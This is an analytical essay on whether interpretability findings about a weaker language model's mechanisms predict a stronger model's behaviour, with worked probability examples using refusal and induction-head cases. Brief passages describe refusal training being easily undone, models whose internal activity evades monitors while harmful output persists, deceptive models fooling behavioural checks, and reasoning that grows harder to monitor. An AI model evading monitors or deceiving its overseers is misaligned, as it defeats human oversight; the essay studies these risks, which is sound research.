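This has the same form as the earlier expression for a correct forecast. But *r* is stricter than the chance that the target has the mechanism, because a stronger model can keep an attention head that no longer affects the model's behavior.

The figures in these examples are invented. Suppose that *a* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.5. The forecast is 0.905 if *r* is 0.9, and 0.635 if *r* is 0.3. If *b* is 0.9 instead, the forecast is 0.915 even with *r* at 0.3, slightly higher than in the first case, although the old mechanism has probably lost its role. A change in *r* moves the forecast by that change multiplied by *a* − *b*, so persistence matters only to the extent that *a* and *b* differ.

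A forecaster can accept both arguments about projection, because they concern different parts of this expression. Experiments on the studied model show how its mechanism responds to changed conditions, so causal invariance supports an estimate of *a*. Multiple realizability is a reason to doubt that *r* is close to 1 and to ask what *b* might be.

Someone who knows *a* and *r* but nothing about *b* can say only that the probability lies between *ra* and *ra* + (1 − *r*). With *a* at 0.95 and *r* at 0.9, the range is 0.855 to 0.955. If *r* falls to 0.3, the range becomes 0.285 to 0.985, which is too wide to be a useful forecast. Narrowing it requires behavioural evidence, preferably from models known to work in different ways.

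The expression assumes that the mechanism either controls the output or doesn't, but real models often use several mechanisms at once. A forecaster can handle this by estimating *r* separately for each kind of prompt. If a stronger model still has induction heads but also has another mechanism for misspelt names, *r* might be 0.9 for correctly spelt names and 0.1 for misspelt ones.

### Two mechanisms behind one behaviour

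Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests in every test. It might be responding to the harm an answer could do, or just to words that were common in the requests it learned to refuse. We want to forecast whether a stronger model will refuse dangerous requests in unfamiliar wording. The probability that it will is 0.95 if its refusals still depend on harm, 0.1 if they still depend on those words, and 0.5 if another mechanism has replaced the original one.

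| Probability that the mechanism still governs (*r*) | Forecast if refusals were harm-based | Forecast if refusals were word-based | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.905 | 0.14 | 0.765 |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.635 | 0.38 | 0.255 |

The difference is always 0.85 × *r*, so knowing which mechanism the studied model has becomes less valuable as replacement becomes more likely. It still has some value when *r* is low, because a developer would want to know about a 25-percentage-point difference in how often a model refuses.

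The calculation assumes that both mechanisms are equally likely to persist. Developers who notice that refusals fail on unusual wording will train against the failure, which should make the word-based mechanism less likely to last. If *r* were 0.3 for the word-based mechanism and stayed at 0.9 for the harm-based one, the forecasts would be 0.38 and 0.905, respectively.

Researchers could also tell these two mechanisms apart by rewording the requests, without looking inside the model. Knowing the mechanism helps only when the prompts that would reveal the difference are hard to think of or hard to make realistic, as when a model may recognise that it is being tested.

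Sharkey and colleagues cite studies suggesting that existing fine-tuning methods mostly make shallow changes to a model's representations and circuits, and infer that someone could easily undo its training to refuse. Fine-tuning can also hide an ability of the original model in a way that simple changes reverse. So it may be safer to assume that further training will preserve the mechanism behind a dangerous ability than the mechanism that keeps a model from using it. These studies do not establish whether the much longer reinforcement learning that developers now use makes equally shallow changes.

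### What should make a mechanism persist

Nobody has measured *r* for a large sample of mechanisms, so a forecaster has to estimate it from indirect signs, some of which are better supported than others.

| Factor | Likely effect | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism does something close to the training objective | Raises *r*, and often *b* too | Evidence that such mechanisms form in many models; conjecture that they stay in charge |
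| The mechanism is simple | Makes it more likely to form | Some evidence; little sign that simple mechanisms last longer |
| The mechanism forms early in training | Unclear | Early mechanisms have both lasted and given way |
| The two models share an architecture | Raises *r* | Evidence from comparisons of model families, which also differ in their data |
| The stronger model has spare capacity | Lets old and new mechanisms coexist | Conflicting results from small networks |
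| Training rewards the behaviour | Raises *b* | Evidence for ordinary text; conjecture for unfamiliar prompts |

Trott uses closeness to the training objective to explain why induction heads are such good candidates for generalization. They operate on tokens, the units the model learns to predict, and researchers did not have to define their function in terms of a human concept. Tracking earlier tokens is also an obvious way to predict the next one. Trott chose previous-token heads for the Pythia experiment because they are useful in the same way and simple enough to expect even in small models.

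The experiment is consistent with these expectations but does not test them. A test would also need to include components that are complicated or remote from next-token prediction, to see whether they generalize less well. Trott presents the study as a minimum standard the field should be able to meet. If findings about such a simple component did not carry over between models with the same training data, there would be little hope that findings about other components would.

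A mechanism's simplicity and early formation are poor guides to whether it will remain dominant, because the first solution a network finds may not be its best. In the small networks described earlier, counting pairs of symbols replaced counting single symbols, and rotation replaced memorised sums. Pythia's arithmetic heuristics, by contrast, mostly lasted from the first checkpoint researchers examined. Induction heads fall in between, since large models still have them but they matter much less for few-shot learning. It seems more useful to ask whether a stronger model could do an early mechanism's job better in another way.

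A shared architecture has the best support, from Sun and Toneva's comparison of GPT-2 with Pythia and Venkatesh's comparison of Pythia with Qwen2.5. There is little evidence about more distant architectures. Sharkey and colleagues report that some methods developed on transformers also work on state space models, which can process text without attention, but that does not show that findings from transformers also hold there.

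### Side effects of useful mechanisms

Closeness to the training objective tends to raise both *r* and *b*. If training strongly rewards a behaviour, the old mechanism may well persist, but a replacement would probably produce the same behaviour, so knowing about the old mechanism hardly changes the forecast.

Knowledge of a mechanism should matter most for its side effects, meaning behaviour that training does not reward but that follows from a mechanism it does reward. For example, the models of Olsson and colleagues predicted the first "Mrs Potter" less well once they had begun to copy. A model that keeps a record of each character would be less likely to make this mistake. Here *r* could be high, because copying usually helps, while *a* and *b* are far apart.

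But training also works against side effects. Frequent mistakes raise the loss, so a stronger model will probably learn to avoid them, as some larger models do by using the context to choose between "San Antonio" and "San Francisco". The side effects that remain should be those that rarely matter in training. Researchers could test this conjecture by listing the side effects of a circuit in a small model and checking which appear in larger models that still depend on the same circuit.

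### How spare capacity changes a mechanism

Extra capacity may change only part of a mechanism. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes versions of an image classifier that cover a 300-fold range in size. A single neuron in a smaller network may respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network has separate neurons for specific kinds. Someone extrapolating from the smaller network would be right to predict that the larger one has neurons for cars, but wrong to predict that disabling one of them removes the response to every car.

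Cammarata describes something similar within single neurons during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to have unrelated functions developed this way. If so, extension would be common even within a single component, and a description of an early checkpoint would often remain true but become incomplete.

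Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The essay reports similar findings in open language models with up to trillions of parameters, but testingthewaters (2026) objects in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders cannot tell whether such methods work on leading developers' models with unpublished architectures. A neuron's responses are also weaker evidence of persistence than the effects of disabling it.

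As a model grows, its functions can merge as well as divide. According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a summary of Anthropic's research, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

### Whether stronger models become more alike

Some AI safety researchers expect the problem to grow with capability. They describe neural computations as multiply realizable, and cite self-repair as a sign that a network can reach the same output by several routes. Other experiments have shown that a model's internal activity can change enough to evade monitors while its harmful output stays the same. A more capable model presumably has more such routes, which would make *r* fall as capability rises.

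These experiments are good evidence that networks are flexible, but they do not establish how often training uses that flexibility. They show how one model responds when someone disables a layer or attacks it, and do not compare the mechanisms of a weaker and a stronger model after ordinary training. Self-repair is compatible with a high *r*, since the usual layer performs most of the relevant computation until someone disables it.

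The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) predicts that larger models trained on more data will represent things in increasingly similar ways. Trott suggests that, if this is right, better models might also converge on similar mechanisms. Trott's own results weakly support this. In pairs of Pythia models of different sizes, previous-token heads developed along more similar curves when the models were larger. But the largest model had only 410 million parameters, all the curves were very similar, and the result is about when the heads develop.

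The disagreement comes from two effects of size that can occur together. A larger network can implement more solutions, but training may also be more likely to find the one with the lowest loss. A forecast depends on how much the solutions that training actually finds vary. Researchers could measure this by training models from several random seeds at each of several sizes and using interventions to compare the mechanisms behind one behaviour. If the mechanisms were more similar across seeds at larger sizes, the expectation that the problem grows with capability would look wrong, at least for that behaviour.

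Convergence among strong models would still help less with extrapolating from a weak one, because two large models might share a mechanism that a small model cannot learn. Convergence would, however, be a good reason to study the largest model available, even if the analysis is less complete.

### What interpretability researchers now expect

Forecasting stronger models was an early aim of research on mechanisms. testingthewaters quotes a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who hoped that reverse engineering might help people anticipate safety problems in powerful models not yet built.

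Sharkey and colleagues divide this aim into predicting how a model will behave in new situations and predicting which abilities will appear during training or fine-tuning. They call accurate prediction in new scenarios or regimes difficult, "arguably impossible", without understanding the model's internals. This claim is too strong for quantities such as pretraining loss, which developers forecast well from small models. It is more plausible for rare behaviours, because tests may not include the circumstances that produce them.

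Sharkey and colleagues also discuss enumerative safety, a more ambitious use of mechanisms. If researchers could identify every component of a model and found none concerned with biological weapons, they could predict that the model probably couldn't help anyone make one. This kind of conclusion is especially hard to project to a stronger model. The best case for projecting what a model can do is extension, in which the stronger model keeps all the old mechanisms and adds some. Every claim that a certain mechanism exists then remains true, but a claim that no dangerous mechanism exists may become false, because one of the new mechanisms could be dangerous.

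They add that researchers would have to describe how mechanisms change throughout training, as well as how they work in a finished model. Most studies also explain a single prediction, whereas using an ability often takes many steps. An account of how a model chooses its next token could be correct for the stronger model and still explain little about how that model carries out a long programming task.

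Neel Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to make safeguards highly reliable, but argues against that view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). A deceptive model could defeat behavioural methods by giving whatever answers people want. Nanda argues that internal methods also fall short of high reliability, because their tools have inherent errors and it is very hard to show that researchers have not missed something. Nanda doubts that either approach can be highly reliable against superintelligence without a breakthrough, and recommends combining them. Nanda is less sure how the prospects would change if large numbers of AI systems did the research.

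Combining methods helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If two checks each miss a fifth of dangerous models and their errors are independent, both miss only 4 per cent, but if they always fail on the same models, the second check adds nothing. Forecasts are probably closer to the second case than Nanda's examples are, which concern models that researchers can examine. When another mechanism takes over, the projection from the old mechanism fails, and the behavioural trend may break for the same reason. However, internal measurements can reveal a change before it affects behaviour, as they did in the modular-addition network.

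Two leading research groups have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reports a shift from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, and now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

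Lindsey's reasons mostly concern existing models. Investigators need to know why a model misbehaved, and written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what a model computes. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers who inspect each model directly do not have to extrapolate from its predecessor.

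The change of priorities is therefore weak evidence about whether mechanisms persist. It does suggest that researchers will not soon have a complete account of one model to compare with the next. One of the needs Lindsey lists is still to forecast how training will shape the alignment of future models. A partial account may be enough for that if it covers the stages where the next model is likely to differ.

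### Tracing a mechanism into an existing model

A researcher could use such a partial account by following Steel's comparative process tracing, which compares two systems only at the stages where they are likely to differ. If the target model already exists, the researcher can combine evidence from models of intermediate size, early checkpoints of the target, and a few well-chosen tests of the finished target.

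Testing intermediate models shortens the extrapolation. Suppose that a mechanism has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each tripling in size, that these chances are independent, and that a mechanism does not return once lost. Going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters takes three triplings, so the mechanism has a 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, chance of surviving. If researchers confirm that it still governs the behaviour at 9 billion, only one tripling remains and the chance rises to 90 per cent.

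Researchers should measure how much the behaviour depends on the mechanism at each size, not just whether the mechanism is present. If disabling it lowers accuracy by 70 percentage points at 1 billion parameters, 55 at 3 billion and 40 at 9 billion, it may well matter even less at 27 billion. Yin and Steinhardt's results for few-shot learning show this kind of decline in practice.

The series is informative only if its models resemble the target in other ways. Studying a set of Pythia models could not have shown how concentrated the circuits in Qwen2.5 are. Even a well-matched series can miss a mechanism that needs more layers than any model in the series has.

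Early checkpoints of the target avoid the problem of matching because they come from the target's own training run. A developer who looks for a mechanism after 2 per cent of the run can still change the data or stop. But the results can mislead. In the Pythia models, a check at 2 per cent would have found the induction heads that later lost much of their importance and missed the function vector heads that formed afterwards. Developers also mostly train refusals after pretraining, so an early checkpoint can't contain the finished refusal mechanism. The developer would have to repeat the check at the end of each stage of training.

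The third source of evidence requires some judgment about where the models are likely to differ. Every transformer needs attention to repeat an unfamiliar name, so finding that the target uses it shows almost nothing about which mechanism is at work. More informative tests concern stages at which models have differed before:

- Disabling the previous-token heads shows whether the copying still depends on them, as it does in the two-layer circuit.
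- Disabling induction heads while sparing function vector heads, and then the reverse, shows which kind the behaviour relies on more.
- Blocking attention to the surname when the name is a famous one shows whether the model can recall it without the prompt.

In each case the researcher also has to rule out backups.

People who can't access the target's internals have to rely on revealing prompts, such as the texts about Marie Oduya and the two women called Ilse. These tests may rule out the projected mechanism, but a target that passes could still be using a different mechanism that produces the same outputs.

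This procedure partly escapes the extrapolator's circle. Testing every head in a large model takes a lot of compute, but researchers learn from studying the smaller model which few tests to run and what result to expect from each. If the target passes, they have reason to raise *r* for untested prompts. If it fails, the forecast depends mostly on *b*.

### Targets that nobody has trained

Most of this evidence is unavailable for a model that does not exist yet. Researchers have only the series of smaller models, and the new model will lie beyond the end of it. They can then estimate *r* only from how the mechanism has responded to changes in the training recipe, such as more parameters or another kind of attention.

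If a developer will build the next model by training an existing one further or by copying layers from a smaller one, researchers can examine the parameters from which it will start. A mechanism found in those parameters is more likely to be present in the next model, though later training can still reduce its role. If the next model will start from random parameters, with a new architecture and new data, researchers have no comparable evidence, and *r* should be much less certain.

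For such a model, multiple realizability usually matters more than causal invariance. An invariant mechanism gives a good estimate of *a*, but *r* is unknown, so the forecast depends heavily on *b*. If training clearly rewards the behaviour, *b* is probably high and the forecast is fairly safe even without knowledge of mechanisms. If the forecast is about behaviour on unfamiliar prompts, *b* is uncertain too, and neither a behavioural trend nor a circuit diagram from a smaller model is enough.

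How much uncertainty is acceptable depends on the decision. Trott concludes from Steel's book that many extrapolations in biology and social science, perhaps most, are premature, and that whether this matters depends on what could be gained or lost in each case. A forecast that is right nine times in ten is good enough for choosing which heads to examine first in the next model, but not for releasing that model unexamined if, in the tenth case, it helps someone build a weapon.
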